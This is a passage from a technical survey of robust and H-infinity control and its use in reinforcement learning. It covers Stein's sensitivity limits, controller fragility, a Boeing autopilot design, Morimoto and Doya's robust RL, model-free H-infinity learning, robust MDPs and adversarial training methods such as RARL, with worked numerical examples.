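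The share of wins also depends on the mix of disturbances. In the tank, the worst-case controller, u = −x, produces two units of output energy per unit of disturbance energy at every frequency. For LQR the ratio falls from 3.62 for a steady inflow to 0.72 for one that alternates at every step. The worst-case controller is better against oscillations with a period longer than about 6.7 steps, and LQR is better against faster ones. A test with more ramps and fewer vibrations would give a different percentage, so 30 per cent is not a general rate.

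### Limits that no design method removes

Guaranteed performance can be poor because the plant allows nothing better, rather than because the design is conservative. Gunter Stein of Honeywell made this point in "Respect the Unstable", a 1989 lecture published in 2003. He worried that the new design methods made it easy to overlook limits that hold for every linear controller.

The main limit is an integral that Hendrik Bode had found for stable plants in the 1940s and that later researchers extended to unstable ones. If the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, the sensitivity S that Zames had studied satisfies

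∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the plant's unstable poles), integrated over all positive frequencies

In these simple examples, an unstable pole is the rate at which the plant runs away without control. Where |S| is below 1, feedback suppresses disturbances and log |S| is negative. To compensate, the designer has to accept |S| above 1 at other frequencies. Stein compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

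In theory the designer could spread the dirt thinly over very high frequencies. In practice, motors, delays and vibrations limit the range in which feedback works. If that range ends at Ω, and |S| is close to 1 beyond it, the peak of |S| for a plant with one unstable pole p is at least

e^(πp/Ω)

The one-metre pendulum has p = 3.1 radians per second. With a usable range of 20 radians per second, the peak is at least 1.6, even if the controller only keeps the pendulum upright. Suppressing disturbances tenfold below 2 radians per second raises the minimum to 2.2. A 10-centimetre pendulum has p = 9.9, so with the same usable range the peak is at least 4.7 even without any disturbance suppression. Stein's example, the experimental X-29 aircraft with forward-swept wings, has an unstable pole near 6 and a usable range of about 40 radians per second, so its minimum peak is also 1.6.

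No choice of weights, scalings or disturbance sets changes these numbers. An engineer who finds a large worst-case gain should therefore compute the limit before blaming the method, because a faster actuator may help more than a better controller.

### Controllers that fail when their own numbers shift

In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?* (1997), Lee Keel and Shankar Bhattacharyya looked at errors in the controller itself. They took controllers that several optimal methods had produced, including H-infinity and μ designs, and changed the coefficients slightly. In some examples tiny changes made the loop unstable. One plant was

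(s − 1)/(s² − s − 2)

with a controller designed to keep the loop stable while the plant's gain rose to as much as 3.5 times its nominal value. Changing the controller's coefficients by less than one part in a million was enough to destabilise it.

This plant is hard to control by Stein's standards. Its unstable pole at 2 and zero at 1 force the peak of |S| to at least 3 under any controller. They also prevent any single linear controller from tolerating gains that vary by more than a factor of 4. A design that covers every gain from 1 to 3.5 must therefore fail at some gain between 0.875 and 1. The specification did not require any margin below 1, and the optimised design has almost none.

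In a 1998 comment in the same journal, Pertti Mäkilä disputed how general the finding was and pointed to how the controllers were parametrised. His objection has merit. For example, a controller whose denominator is (s + 1)⁶ has six poles at −1. If a program stores the expanded polynomial and the constant term is wrong by a millionth, each pole moves by 0.1. If it stores six first-order filters in series, an error of a millionth in one filter moves one pole by a millionth.

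Storing the controller in a better form does not fix every design, though. Reducing all the numerator coefficients by 1 per cent affects the loop in the same way as reducing the plant's gain by 1 per cent. A loop with no margin for a reduction in gain will then fail, however the program stores the controller. So a narrower version of Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning still holds. An optimal controller is robust only to the errors that its specification covers, and engineers have to check for robustness to other errors separately.

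### An autopilot for landing

A design from Boeing combined these tools with ordinary checks. *Design of Localizer Capture and Track Modes for a Lateral Autopilot* (Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel, 1990) describes an autopilot that uses the ailerons and rudder to turn a transport aircraft onto the radio beam marking the runway's centre line and keep it there. Every control and sensor loop had to tolerate a gain error of 4 decibels, a factor of about 1.6 either way, together with a phase error of 40 degrees.

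The team searched for the smallest feasible γ in the usual way, with the worst-case gain of LQR as the upper limit, but spent most of its effort choosing z, w and the weights. The performance output contained the integrated errors in sideslip and in position relative to the beam, so that a steady crosswind would leave no permanent error. Increasing the weight on an integrated error made that loop faster, while increasing the weight on the rudder or ailerons made them respond more slowly. The team adjusted the weights until the position loop reached a bandwidth of 0.12 radians per second and the sideslip loop reached 1 radian per second.

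After several rounds, the design still failed one requirement. The Dutch roll, an oscillation that combines yawing and rolling, had a damping ratio of about 0.25, but the specification required at least 0.4. Adding two other states to z helped only slightly. Adding the sideslip angle solved the problem after a few adjustments, because sideslip responds most strongly at the Dutch roll's frequency. H-infinity design reduces the highest peak in the frequency response, so a designer can damp an oscillation by choosing an output whose response peaks at that oscillation's frequency.

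Kaminer and colleagues estimated the model error from 14 flight conditions, the lowest and highest permitted speeds at each of seven flap settings. They designed for one condition and measured how far the aerodynamic coefficients in the others departed from it. They used the largest departures as bounds on three uncertain blocks, for the effects of sideslip, ailerons and rudder, and called these bounds conservative. A few rounds of adjusting the weights produced a design that met the specification, so they did not use μ synthesis.

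The nominal controller provided too little damping in several of the 14 flight conditions, so the team varied the controller's gains with the flight condition. The resulting controller's lowest Dutch roll damping ratio across all 14 was 0.45, and every control and sensor loop met the margin requirement. The margin checks covered simultaneous gain and phase errors, but only in one loop at a time, the weakness that Lehtomaki and colleagues had pointed out in 1980.

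Kaminer and colleagues doubted that anyone could ever automate the translation of requirements into weights, because specifications are so diverse. Ten years later, in *Weight Selection in Robust Control*, Lanzon (2000) developed optimisation algorithms to help choose weights for μ synthesis and for another H-infinity method, loop shaping.

The last check on the autopilot was a simulated approach that started 5,000 feet to the side of the beam, in a steady crosswind of 15 feet per second. The aircraft reached the beam with negligible overshoot, and its sideways acceleration stayed below 0.005 g, half the level at which passengers feel discomfort. The simulation included the controller's limits on bank angle but used a linear model of the aircraft, and the paper reports no flight test.

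## The first reinforcement learning built on H-infinity control, from 2000 on

The Boeing team could solve the H-infinity equations directly because it had a linear model of its aircraft. A reinforcement learner usually has no such equations, and it often trains in a simulator that differs from the machine it will later control. In 2000 Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, working in Japan, proposed letting the learner play the H-infinity game during training. They called this robust reinforcement learning and published a journal version in 2005.

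### The game written as a reward

Morimoto and Doya work in continuous time. An ordinary learner collects a reward r(x, u) and discounts it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is a time constant that plays the role of the discount factor β. They add a second term to the reward:

q = r(x, u) + γ²|w|²

A second policy, the disturber, chooses w to minimize the discounted total of q, with γ²|w|² as the penalty for each disturbance. When r = −|z|², q is the negative of the H-infinity game's payoff.

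The value V(x) is the discounted total from state x when both players do their best. It satisfies a discounted Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

V(x)/τ = max over u, min over w of [ r(x, u) + γ²|w|² + V′ẋ ]

V′ is the row of partial derivatives of V, and in the undiscounted game the left side is zero.

The critic learns V from the temporal-difference error, the continuous-time counterpart of the gap in the Bellman equation:

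δ = r + γ²|w|² − V/τ + dV/dt

If V is correct and both players act optimally, δ is zero. A positive δ means events went better than V predicted, so the algorithm raises V for the states the plant has recently visited.

The actor and the disturber each add random exploration noise, n_u and n_w, to their outputs A_u(x) and A_w(x). Their parameters change at the rates

actor: + η_u δ n_u ∂A_u/∂(parameter)

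disturber: − η_w δ n_w ∂A_w/∂(parameter)

where η_u and η_w are learning rates. Suppose the noise happened to push the pendulum to the left and δ came out positive. The actor then shifts towards pushing left in that state. The disturber does the opposite with its own noise, moving away from whatever raised δ. Neither rule requires a model of the plant.

Morimoto and Doya also describe a variant for plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + k(x)w with a reward that includes −uᵀRu. It replaces the actor and the disturber by formulas that read both best replies from the slope of V:

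u = ½R⁻¹gᵀV′ᵀ and w = −½γ⁻²kᵀV′ᵀ

This variant needs g and k, or learned estimates of them.

### Two tests on a pendulum

The first test used the one-metre pendulum with a 1 kg weight, linearised around the upright position, with γ = 2.0. The exact value function is then quadratic, so the critic has only three numbers to learn. With the slope formulas, all three converged to the solution of the Riccati equation. With the actor-disturber-critic, each player's two gains came close to the exact values over about 300 trials. In both cases, learning began from a controller that already stabilised the pendulum.

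In the second test, the pendulum had to swing up from below and balance. The reward was cos θ − 1 − 0.04u², γ was 0.22, and a network of Gaussian functions represented V. After 1,000 trials, both the robust learner and a standard one could swing up and balance the nominal pendulum, though the standard one needed fewer swings. Morimoto and Doya then raised the pendulum's mass from 1 to 3 kg and the friction coefficient from 0.01 to 0.3. The robust policy still succeeded, but the standard one failed. Both learners used the slope formulas, so Morimoto and Doya tried the model-free version only on the linear pendulum.

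The two values of γ are on different scales, because the penalty on squared torque is 1 in the first test and 0.04 in the second. For this pendulum, where control and disturbance are both torques, the undiscounted game near the upright position has a solution only if γ exceeds the square root of the penalty, which is 1 in the first test and 0.2 in the second. In the first test, γ was therefore twice the limit, and in the second it was only 10 per cent above the limit.

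That closeness probably explains much of the result. The table solves the Riccati equation near the upright position for the swing-up reward, without discounting.

| | Standard | Robust, γ = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Torque per radian of lean, newton-metres | 20.2 | 114 |
| Heaviest weight it can balance | 2.1 kg | 11.6 kg |
| Longest extra delay it tolerates | 0.19 s | 0.04 s |

Holding a 3 kg weight upright takes at least 29.4 newton-metres of torque per radian. A standard learner that found the optimum could not hold this weight upright, even if it managed to raise it. Discounting would lower both torques somewhat. The stiffer controller, however, is almost five times less tolerant of delay, as the last row shows.

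Morimoto and Doya did not measure a worst-case gain or a stability margin, and they report no repeated runs. They changed weight and friction together, so their results cannot separate the two effects, and they did not try a delay or a lighter weight. They also did not compare their policy with a standard learner that had a smaller penalty on torque. Lowering that penalty from 0.04 to 0.0017 would be enough to balance a 3 kg weight without a disturber, according to the same Riccati equation.

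### What remains of the gain bound

With a discount, the game guarantees only a bound on discounted energies. For a plant that starts at rest it reads

∫ e^(−t/τ)|z|² dt ≤ γ² ∫ e^(−t/τ)|w|² dt

Energy that appears late in the run hardly counts on the left side, so the true worst-case gain can be larger than γ. Consider the unstable plant ẋ = x + u + w with |z|² = x² + u². For γ = 2 the discounted Riccati equation is

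2P − 0.75P² + 1 = P/τ, with u = −Px

| Time constant τ | Controller gain P | True worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| no discounting | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.87 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 9.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | infinite (unstable loop) |

At τ = 1 the controller already fails to meet the bound of 2, and at τ = 0.4 it no longer stabilizes the plant. The equation has a positive solution in every row, so a learner could converge to any of these controllers with no sign of a problem. Here, a time constant well above the time the plant takes to diverge avoids the problem. Morimoto and Doya do not state the τ they used.

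Approximating V weakens the guarantee in another way. Let C be the learned cost, meaning V with its sign reversed, and suppose C is never negative. Let e(x) be the amount by which C violates the undiscounted equation in state x. Completing the square then gives

‖z‖² ≤ γ²‖w‖² + C(x(0)) + ∫ e(x(t)) dt

The original bound still holds if e is zero or negative everywhere. Temporal-difference learning makes e small on average over the states visited in training, which is a much weaker property. If a disturbance can hold the plant in a state rarely visited in training where e is positive, the last term keeps growing while the plant stays there.

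The third change is the general reward. The swing-up reward is still an energy in disguise, since cos θ − 1 = −2 sin²(θ/2), but a reward for walking speed, say, is not. For any reward, exact policies do guarantee that

discounted reward ≥ V(x(0)) − γ² × (discounted energy of w)

This limits how much a disturbance can reduce the reward, which is useful against outside forces. It does not limit how strongly the loop amplifies a signal, and the small-gain theorem covers model error only when that amplification is limited. So although Morimoto and Doya motivate their method with the theorem, it does not apply to the method's general form. Their only evidence for robustness to model error is the one altered pendulum.

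### A walking robot

A pendulum has two state variables, but the simulated two-legged robot in *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (2002) has ten. Morimoto and Atkeson therefore computed V only near one planned movement instead of learning it everywhere. Differential dynamic programming starts from a trial trajectory and works backwards along it. At each step, it approximates the remaining cost by a quadratic function of small changes in state and control, then picks the best change in control. It repeats this pass on the improved trajectory. The minimax version adds disturbance torques w at the ankle and at each of the four joints, and subtracts a penalty wᵀGw from the cost. A smaller G penalizes disturbances less and makes the controller more conservative.

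The method sets the derivatives with respect to u and w to zero simultaneously, so it looks for a local saddle point. Witsenhausen's warning about local searches therefore applies, and the method gives no bound on the gain. It produces a feedback gain for each moment of the stride.

Morimoto and Atkeson compared minimax differential dynamic programming with the ordinary version and with the hand-tuned controller that had supplied the first trajectory. The robot was about 0.4 metres tall and weighed 2 kg. To introduce a model error, they added joint friction that none of the controllers accounted for.

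| | Hand-tuned | Ordinary | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque cost, no added friction | 7.50 | 3.54 | 3.86 |
| Torque cost, moderate friction | 8.97 | 5.23 | 5.87 |
| Steps before falling, three times that friction | 49 | 24 | over 1,000 |

The minimax controller used 9 to 12 per cent more torque than the ordinary one by this squared measure, a small increase given the difference in the last row. The robot fell even sooner with the ordinary controller than with the hand-tuned one, much as LQG controllers had disappointed engineers in the 1970s. But the test suited the minimax method, because friction acts at the joints, where the disturbance torques also act. Morimoto and Atkeson had also chosen G and the other weights for the best combination of robustness and efficiency.

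They then used the robust controller to gather data. Because the robot stayed upright, it could record how its real joints differed from the model, and a second design with the corrected model cut the torque cost under heavy friction from 17.1 to 11.3. Learning could therefore recover some of the performance lost to caution, which a designer with a fixed uncertainty set cannot do.

### Learning the linear controller from data

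Control engineers, by contrast, kept the undiscounted game and its gain bound but did without a model of the plant. In 2007 Asma Al-Tamimi, Frank Lewis and Murad Abu-Khalaf published a Q-learning method for linear H-infinity control in discrete time. Kim and Lewis based their version (*Model-free control design for unknown linear discrete-time systems via Q-learning with LMI*, 2010) on policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Van der Schaft had described this procedure for plants with a known model.

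The water tank shows how one such step works. Let the current policies be u = −Kx and w = Lx. The function Q(x, u, w) is the opponent's payoff if the players choose u and w now and follow the current policies afterwards. For a linear plant with one state, one control input and one disturbance, Q is a quadratic function with six coefficients. Each recorded step from x to the next level x⁺ gives the equation

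Q(x, u, w) − Q(x⁺, −Kx⁺, Lx⁺) = x² + u² − γ²w²

The equation is linear in Q's six coefficients and does not contain the plant's coefficients, so six sufficiently different records determine Q. Setting the derivatives of Q with respect to u and w to zero gives the new K and L. The table uses γ = 2 and starts from LQR with no disturbance. P is the value of a level of 1 under each pair of policies.

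| | K | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.618 | 0 | 1.618 |
| After one step | 0.731 | 0.183 | 1.760 |
| After two steps | 0.759 | 0.190 | 1.758 |
| Exact solution | 0.758 | 0.190 | 1.758 |

Policy iteration converges this fast because it amounts to Newton's method for the game's Riccati equation. Li, Xi and colleagues (2022) showed this for their own version in *Minimax Q-learning design for H∞ control of linear discrete-time systems*.

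The step works only with varied data. If the tank had run under u = −Kx with no inflow, every record would be a multiple of the same equation, leaving one equation for six unknowns. The operator has to add noise to the control input, and the disturbance has to vary and be measured. A disturbance such as a wind gust may be difficult to measure.

The learning must also start from a stabilizing controller. With K = 0, the tank's level never returns to target, so the cost is infinite and the equations have no solution. With K = 2.5, the loop is unstable, but the equations still give P = −5.8, which is impossible because a sum of squares can't be negative. An engineer who knows nothing about a plant may not have a stabilizing controller, so a "model-free" method can still require prior knowledge.

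### Data from any policy

Many of the early methods had a further drawback. They were on-policy, meaning that the plant had to run under the very policies that the algorithm was evaluating. That includes the disturber's policy, and nobody can instruct the wind. Luo, Wu and Huang (2013), in *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning for H∞ Control Design*, removed this requirement for nonlinear plants ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + k(x)w with |z|² = |h(x)|² + |u|². Let V now denote the cost under the policies uᵢ and wᵢ, and let u and w be whatever inputs the plant actually received. Over each short interval,

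V(x(t)) − V(x(t+Δt)) + ∫ V′g(u − uᵢ) dt + ∫ V′k(w − wᵢ) dt = ∫ ( |h|² + |uᵢ|² − γ²|wᵢ|² ) dt

The two integrals on the left correct for the difference between the recorded inputs and the policies under evaluation. The unknown f drops out because the measured change in x already includes its effect, but g and k must be known. Luo and colleagues write V as a weighted sum of chosen functions and find the weights by least squares. The new policies again follow from the slope of V, and every iteration uses the same data. *H∞ Optimal Control of Unknown Linear Discrete-Time Systems* extended this reuse of data to linear plants in discrete time.

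In a test on a linear model of an F-16 aircraft, 100 samples were enough for the weights to reach the Riccati solution in five iterations. The model is stable without control, so starting with no control was safe. For nonlinear plants, the method is guaranteed to converge to the exact solution only as the number of functions in V grows. Luo and colleagues add that the method must start close to the solution, and that choosing the starting point and the input signals still depends on experience.

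In the nonlinear test by Luo and colleagues, the algorithm converged, but this may prove little about the controller. They used a standard benchmark in which a rotating weight has to bring a cart on a spring to rest, with a target of γ = 6. In a simulation with one fading disturbance, the ratio of output to disturbance settled at 3.70, and they concluded that the controller met the target. A simulation with one disturbance can only show that the worst-case gain is at least 3.70, so it does not establish that the gain stays within 6 for every disturbance.

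The published weights give reason for doubt. The theory requires that V never be negative, but the coefficient of the squared rotation angle is −0.46, so V is negative whenever only that angle is off target. With these weights, the loop linearised around the target is stable, but its response to a small sinusoidal disturbance at 1.1 radians per second has a ratio of about 6.8, above the target of 6.

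Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. In *Robust policy iteration for continuous-time stochastic H∞ control problem with unknown dynamics*, Sun and Jia (2024) treat linear plants whose random noise grows with the state and the control input, without knowing any of the plant's matrices. They prove that the iteration ends near the saddle point if the error in every step is small enough. But their starting controller must satisfy an inequality that contains γ, so in effect they need a robustly stabilizing controller before learning begins.

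### A motor controller from 2026

A recent application shows where such learning fits in practice. Li, Liang and Ma (2026), in *Model-Free Current Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motors via ESO-Based Disturbance Feedforward*, use Luo's approach to control the currents in a type of motor common in electric cars and robots. An observer first estimates everything that a very simple model leaves out and cancels it. For each of the two current components, the remaining error e then follows

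ė = αu + w

where α is a scaling factor that the designer picks and w is whatever the observer missed. The learner has to find only 11 numbers, and it did so from 0.05 seconds of simulated operation under a stabilizing controller. Li and colleagues then set the motor's resistance, inductance and magnetic flux together to 20 per cent and to 200 per cent of their nominal values. The controller performed almost as before, without retraining.

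Most of this robustness probably comes from the observer. A rival controller with a similar observer also tracked the currents without lasting error, though with more overshoot, while an H-infinity controller designed from the nominal model did not. The learned part solves a problem that has a formula. With weights q on e² and r on u², the H-infinity gain for the equation above is

K = √(q/r) / √(1 − r/(α²γ²))

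and the designer chooses every number in it. Learning can add something only where the real error departs from this equation. The training data also include w, which depends on the true disturbance. Li and colleagues note that this disturbance is inaccessible in practice, so a real drive would have to reconstruct w from its measurements. They leave hardware tests to future work and give no value for γ.

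### Robust Markov decision processes

While these researchers penalized the energy of a disturbance, others placed the uncertainty in the transition probabilities. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) give each pair of state s and action a its own set 𝒫(s, a) of possible probabilities p for the next state. The robust value satisfies V(s) = max over a, min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r + βV(s′)]. The sets can come from data. Suppose a machine fails in 10 of 100 trials. With Iyengar's 95 per cent confidence set, the controller plans for a failure rate of about 16 per cent. If the machine fails in 1,000 of 10,000 trials, the controller plans for 10.6 per cent. The controller therefore becomes less cautious as data accumulate, whereas an H-infinity designer has to set γ by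 judgement. With sets of this kind, robust dynamic programming takes only a logarithmic factor more computation than the non-robust version.

The recursion holds because nature chooses p separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. Nature has no total budget to spread over time, so it can choose the worst p at every step, as in Bulgakov's problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the order of moves does not matter either, since nature can choose a separate response to each action. But rectangular sets also include plants that cannot exist. If a pendulum's weight is unknown, for example, the set allows it to be heavy when it leans left and light when it leans right. Engineers had met this form of conservatism when they treated structured errors as arbitrary matrices. The method also needs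 a list of all states, which is impractical for a walking robot with ten state variables. When researchers returned to such machines in 2017, they trained neural networks as adversaries instead.

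## Adversarial training in deep reinforcement learning, from 2017 on

By 2017 deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, could teach simulated robots to run and hop, but these policies often failed on a machine whose weight or friction differed from the simulator's. To address this, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained the policy together with a second network, the adversary, which learns to push the robot off balance. The method is known as RARL.

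Pinto and colleagues name H-infinity control as their inspiration and cite Başar and Bernhard's textbook for the idea that a modeling error acts like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force at the feet that opposes motion. They present RARL as an extension of Morimoto and Doya's model-free method to deep networks.

### Training against a learned adversary

At each step both players observe the state s. The policy picks an action a and the adversary picks a force w. The policy tries to maximise, and the adversary to minimise,

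J = E[ Σ r(s, a, w) ], with every force inside a fixed limit

The algorithm holds the adversary fixed and improves the policy for several iterations, then holds the policy fixed and improves the adversary, and repeats. Both players learn by trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a gradient method that limits how far each update can change a network's behaviour. The baseline is TRPO without an adversary.

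Pinto and colleagues ran the tests on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, training 50 policies for each task from different random starts. The table gives the reward of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a pole on a cart | centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
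| Swimmer, three links in a fluid | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper, a single leg | foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL's best policy scored 7 per cent higher than TRPO's on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent higher on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent lower on Hopper and Swimmer. Averaged over all runs, RARL did better on all four tasks. In the linear theory, by contrast, a robust controller always has a higher average cost than LQR, because LQR is exactly optimal for its model. TRPO often stops well short of an optimum, so an adversary can help simply by forcing the policy to explore.

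The adversary learned attacks that make physical sense. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, it pushed the pole further over. When the cart moved fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of motion, so that the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling.

To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues changed the mass of the pole or the robot's torso, then the friction, and, for Hopper and HalfCheetah, both at once. They left out Swimmer because these changes hardly affect it. Over most of the range, RARL policies lost less reward than the baseline. RARL policies also did better against new adversaries trained to attack the finished policies, though they had already been trained against similar adversaries.

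### Comparison with H-infinity design

| | H-infinity design | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint on the disturbance | price γ² per unit of energy | limit on the force at each step |
| Where the disturbance enters | where the designer expects model error or outside forces | body parts chosen by the designer's judgement |
| Frequency weights | from estimates of the model error | none |
| What the controller improves | weighted state error and control effort | any reward, such as running speed |
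| Worst disturbance | follows from an equation | approximated by a trained network |
| Guarantee | bound on the worst-case gain | none |
| Test | gain and margins over a set of plants | reward at selected masses and frictions |

Morimoto and Doya's method penalized the disturber by γ²|w|² for each disturbance w. RARL has no such penalty, so nothing discourages its adversary from using full force wherever force lowers the agent's reward. The limit on that force is the method's only setting for robustness. Pinto and colleagues relate the limit to a risk measure, the average reward over the worst few per cent of possible plants, and argue that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller percentage. No formula connects the limit to the percentage, so a designer cannot tell which plants a given limit covers.

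The limit can also remove the game's saddle point, as a limit on the inflow did in the one-step water tank near its target. If the opponent there may choose between w = 1 and w = −1 by tossing a coin, the designer's best reply is u = 0 and the order of moves no longer matters. Pinto and colleagues assume that the order doesn't matter in their game either. But a network that outputs one preferred push plus some noise can't choose between two opposite pushes by coin toss, and players who take turns adjusting to each other may then cycle without settling.

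Where the adversary pushes matters because the small-gain theorem covers only errors that enter through the same channel as the disturbance. On Hopper and Walker2d, the adversary pushes the feet, but the mass test changes the mass of the torso. RARL's robustness to a heavier torso is therefore an experimental finding that the theory does not explain. The friction test fits the theory better because friction acts at the feet.

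Pinto and colleagues rejected the idea of listing every parameter that might differ from the simulator and training for all the variations, because they thought it "infeasible" to consider every such parameter explicitly. That objection is fair, but H-infinity design also avoids the problem, since it needs a bound on the size of the combined error rather than a complete list. The Boeing team estimated that bound from 14 flight conditions. RARL does not derive its force limit from such an estimate, and its own test varies two parameters that would belong on such a list.

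### Why a force limit gives no small-gain guarantee

The small-gain theorem requires a gain bound that holds for disturbances of every size, because the disturbance from model error grows with the state and the control input. An adversary with a force limit tests the loop only against disturbances up to that limit.

That would be enough for a linear loop, because its response scales with the disturbance. Under LQR, an inflow of at most 1 moves the tank at most 1.62 units from its target, so an inflow of at most 10 moves it at most 16.2. The small-gain argument also works with peak sizes in place of energies, and it then guarantees stability if the coefficient of x is wrong by less than 1/1.62 = 0.62, which is the tank's true limit.

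Robots have motors of limited strength, and neural networks are nonlinear, so their responses do not scale in this way. Suppose the tank's controller is u = −x but the pump can move at most 2 units per step. If the level starts at the target, inflows of size 1 or less never push it more than 1 unit away, so the pump never reaches its limit. Training against an adversary restricted to these inflows therefore reveals no weakness.

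Now let the real tank follow x(t+1) = 1.6x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with a steady inflow of 1:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.18 | 2.48 | 2.97 | 3.75 | 5.00 |

Once the level passes 2, the pump can no longer stop it from rising. The model error adds 0.6 units of disturbance per unit of level, so at a level of 1 the total disturbance is already 1.6, more than the adversary could apply.

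The worst-case gain of the loop with the limited pump is infinite, because a long inflow of more than 2 units overwhelms the pump. The theorem then gives no guarantee, so computing this gain would have exposed the problem. A linear H-infinity design that ignored the pump's limit would also have failed to expose it, since its guarantee for u = −x covers errors up to 0.71.

Raising the adversary's limit too far prevents the policy from learning. If the limit exceeds 2, the adversary can flood the tank whatever the policy does. Pinto and colleagues likewise report that, with their robots, very large forces make training unstable and an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the policy from completing its task.

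### An adversary that shares the controls

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, restored an explicit set of plants. Their adversary interferes with the policy's own actions, in one of two ways. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α. In the noisy version, the plant receives the mixture

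(1 − α)a + αā

where a is the policy's action and ā the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues associate the probabilistic version with sudden pushes and the noisy one with steady forces, such as those from extra weight.

The number α alone determines the set. In the tank with α = 0.1, the noisy version delivers 0.9u + 0.1ū, where the adversary can choose any ū the pump can produce. By choosing ū between −u and u, it can imitate any pump with 80 to 100 per cent of the nominal strength. It can imitate a level that grows by itself only near the target, because it contributes at most a tenth of the pump's capacity.

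The probabilistic version is a robust Markov decision process of the kind studied by Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui. For a finite number of states, Tessler and colleagues proved that at least one optimal policy is deterministic and that the order of moves does not matter. They also gave an alternating algorithm that converges, with each round multiplying the error in the value by at most 1 − η + βη, where η is the step size of the adversary's update. In the noisy version, the best policy may have to randomise, and the order of moves can matter.

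These proofs do not extend to neural networks, and Tessler and colleagues call their deep version a heuristic. It builds on DDPG, an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy. They tuned it on Hopper, then tested it on other MuJoCo tasks with changed masses and random errors in the actions. On most tasks both versions beat plain DDPG, even without disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse on InvertedPendulum, possibly because the adversary was too strong for a task that leaves little room for error. Performance also fell when the adversary received more updates than the policy, although in theory the order of the two should make no difference.

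### Restoring the bound on the ratio

The H-infinity solution for the tank satisfies an inequality at every step:

|z(t)|² − γ²w(t)² ≤ Px(t)² − Px(t+1)²

Control engineers call this a dissipation inequality, and summing it over a run gives the gain bound. For a robot, there is no formula for a function like Px², but researchers can try to learn one with a neural network.

Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, added such an inequality to RARL. With F for the learned function and s′ for the next state, it reads

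E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½(γ²|w| − |r|), on average over the states visited

Training penalizes both players for violations, which pushes the policy towards stability and discourages the adversary from attacks that destroy it. Zhai and colleagues then scaled the masses of two body parts by factors from 0.1 to 1.9, which gave 100 combinations. The table gives the number of combinations in which the policy failed in fewer than 2 per cent of episodes, averaged over seven training runs.

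| Training method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Noisy actions | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Random masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| Dissipation constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

The constraint made the largest difference on Hopper, where it nearly doubled RARL's count. Training with the constraint even beat training on random masses drawn from the test range, except on the single pendulum. The noisy-action method of Tessler and colleagues did worse than using no adversary on three tasks. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a disturbance at the motors may not correspond to a change of mass, which is the same condition on channels discussed earlier.

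In a second test they raised the adversary's force limit from 1.3 to 5.8. On both pendulum tasks, RARL's performance collapsed once the limit passed a certain point, while the constrained method tolerated stronger adversaries. On Hopper, the performance of both methods fluctuated.

Zhai and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter with a policy trained only in simulation. The policy's average error was 39 per cent lower in pitch, 63 per cent lower in roll and 40 per cent higher in yaw than that of a conventional PID controller, which corrects in proportion to the error, its integral and its rate of change. They did not fly a policy trained without the constraint, so the flights do not show how much the constraint contributed.

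The mass results are good evidence that the penalty helps training, but they do not establish a gain bound. The theorem of Zhai and colleagues requires F to be nonnegative and to lie between two multiples of the reward. However, F is trained to match the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. The advantage averages zero, so it is often negative. The inequality also limits the size of r, which makes sense when r measures an error but not when it measures running speed.

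### H-infinity training for legged robots and quadrotors

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, avoided the problem with the reward's sign. They define a cost C as the gap between the highest possible task reward and the actual one, so C is never negative. The robot may then incur a cost of at most η per newton of force:

total of C ≤ η × total of |w|

As in the dissipation inequality, training enforces a version for single steps, with a learned estimate V of future cost:

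E[ η|w| − C(s) + V(s) − V(s′) ] > 0

The adversary maximises C − η|w|, which again penalises force, but in proportion to its magnitude instead of its square. The adversary can apply at most 100 newtons.

The experiments on a simulated four-legged robot isolate the effect of the constraint better than the quadcopter flights do. Long and colleagues trained four policies, with or without the constraint and with either a learned adversary or random forces. They tested each policy on stairs, slopes and uneven ground.

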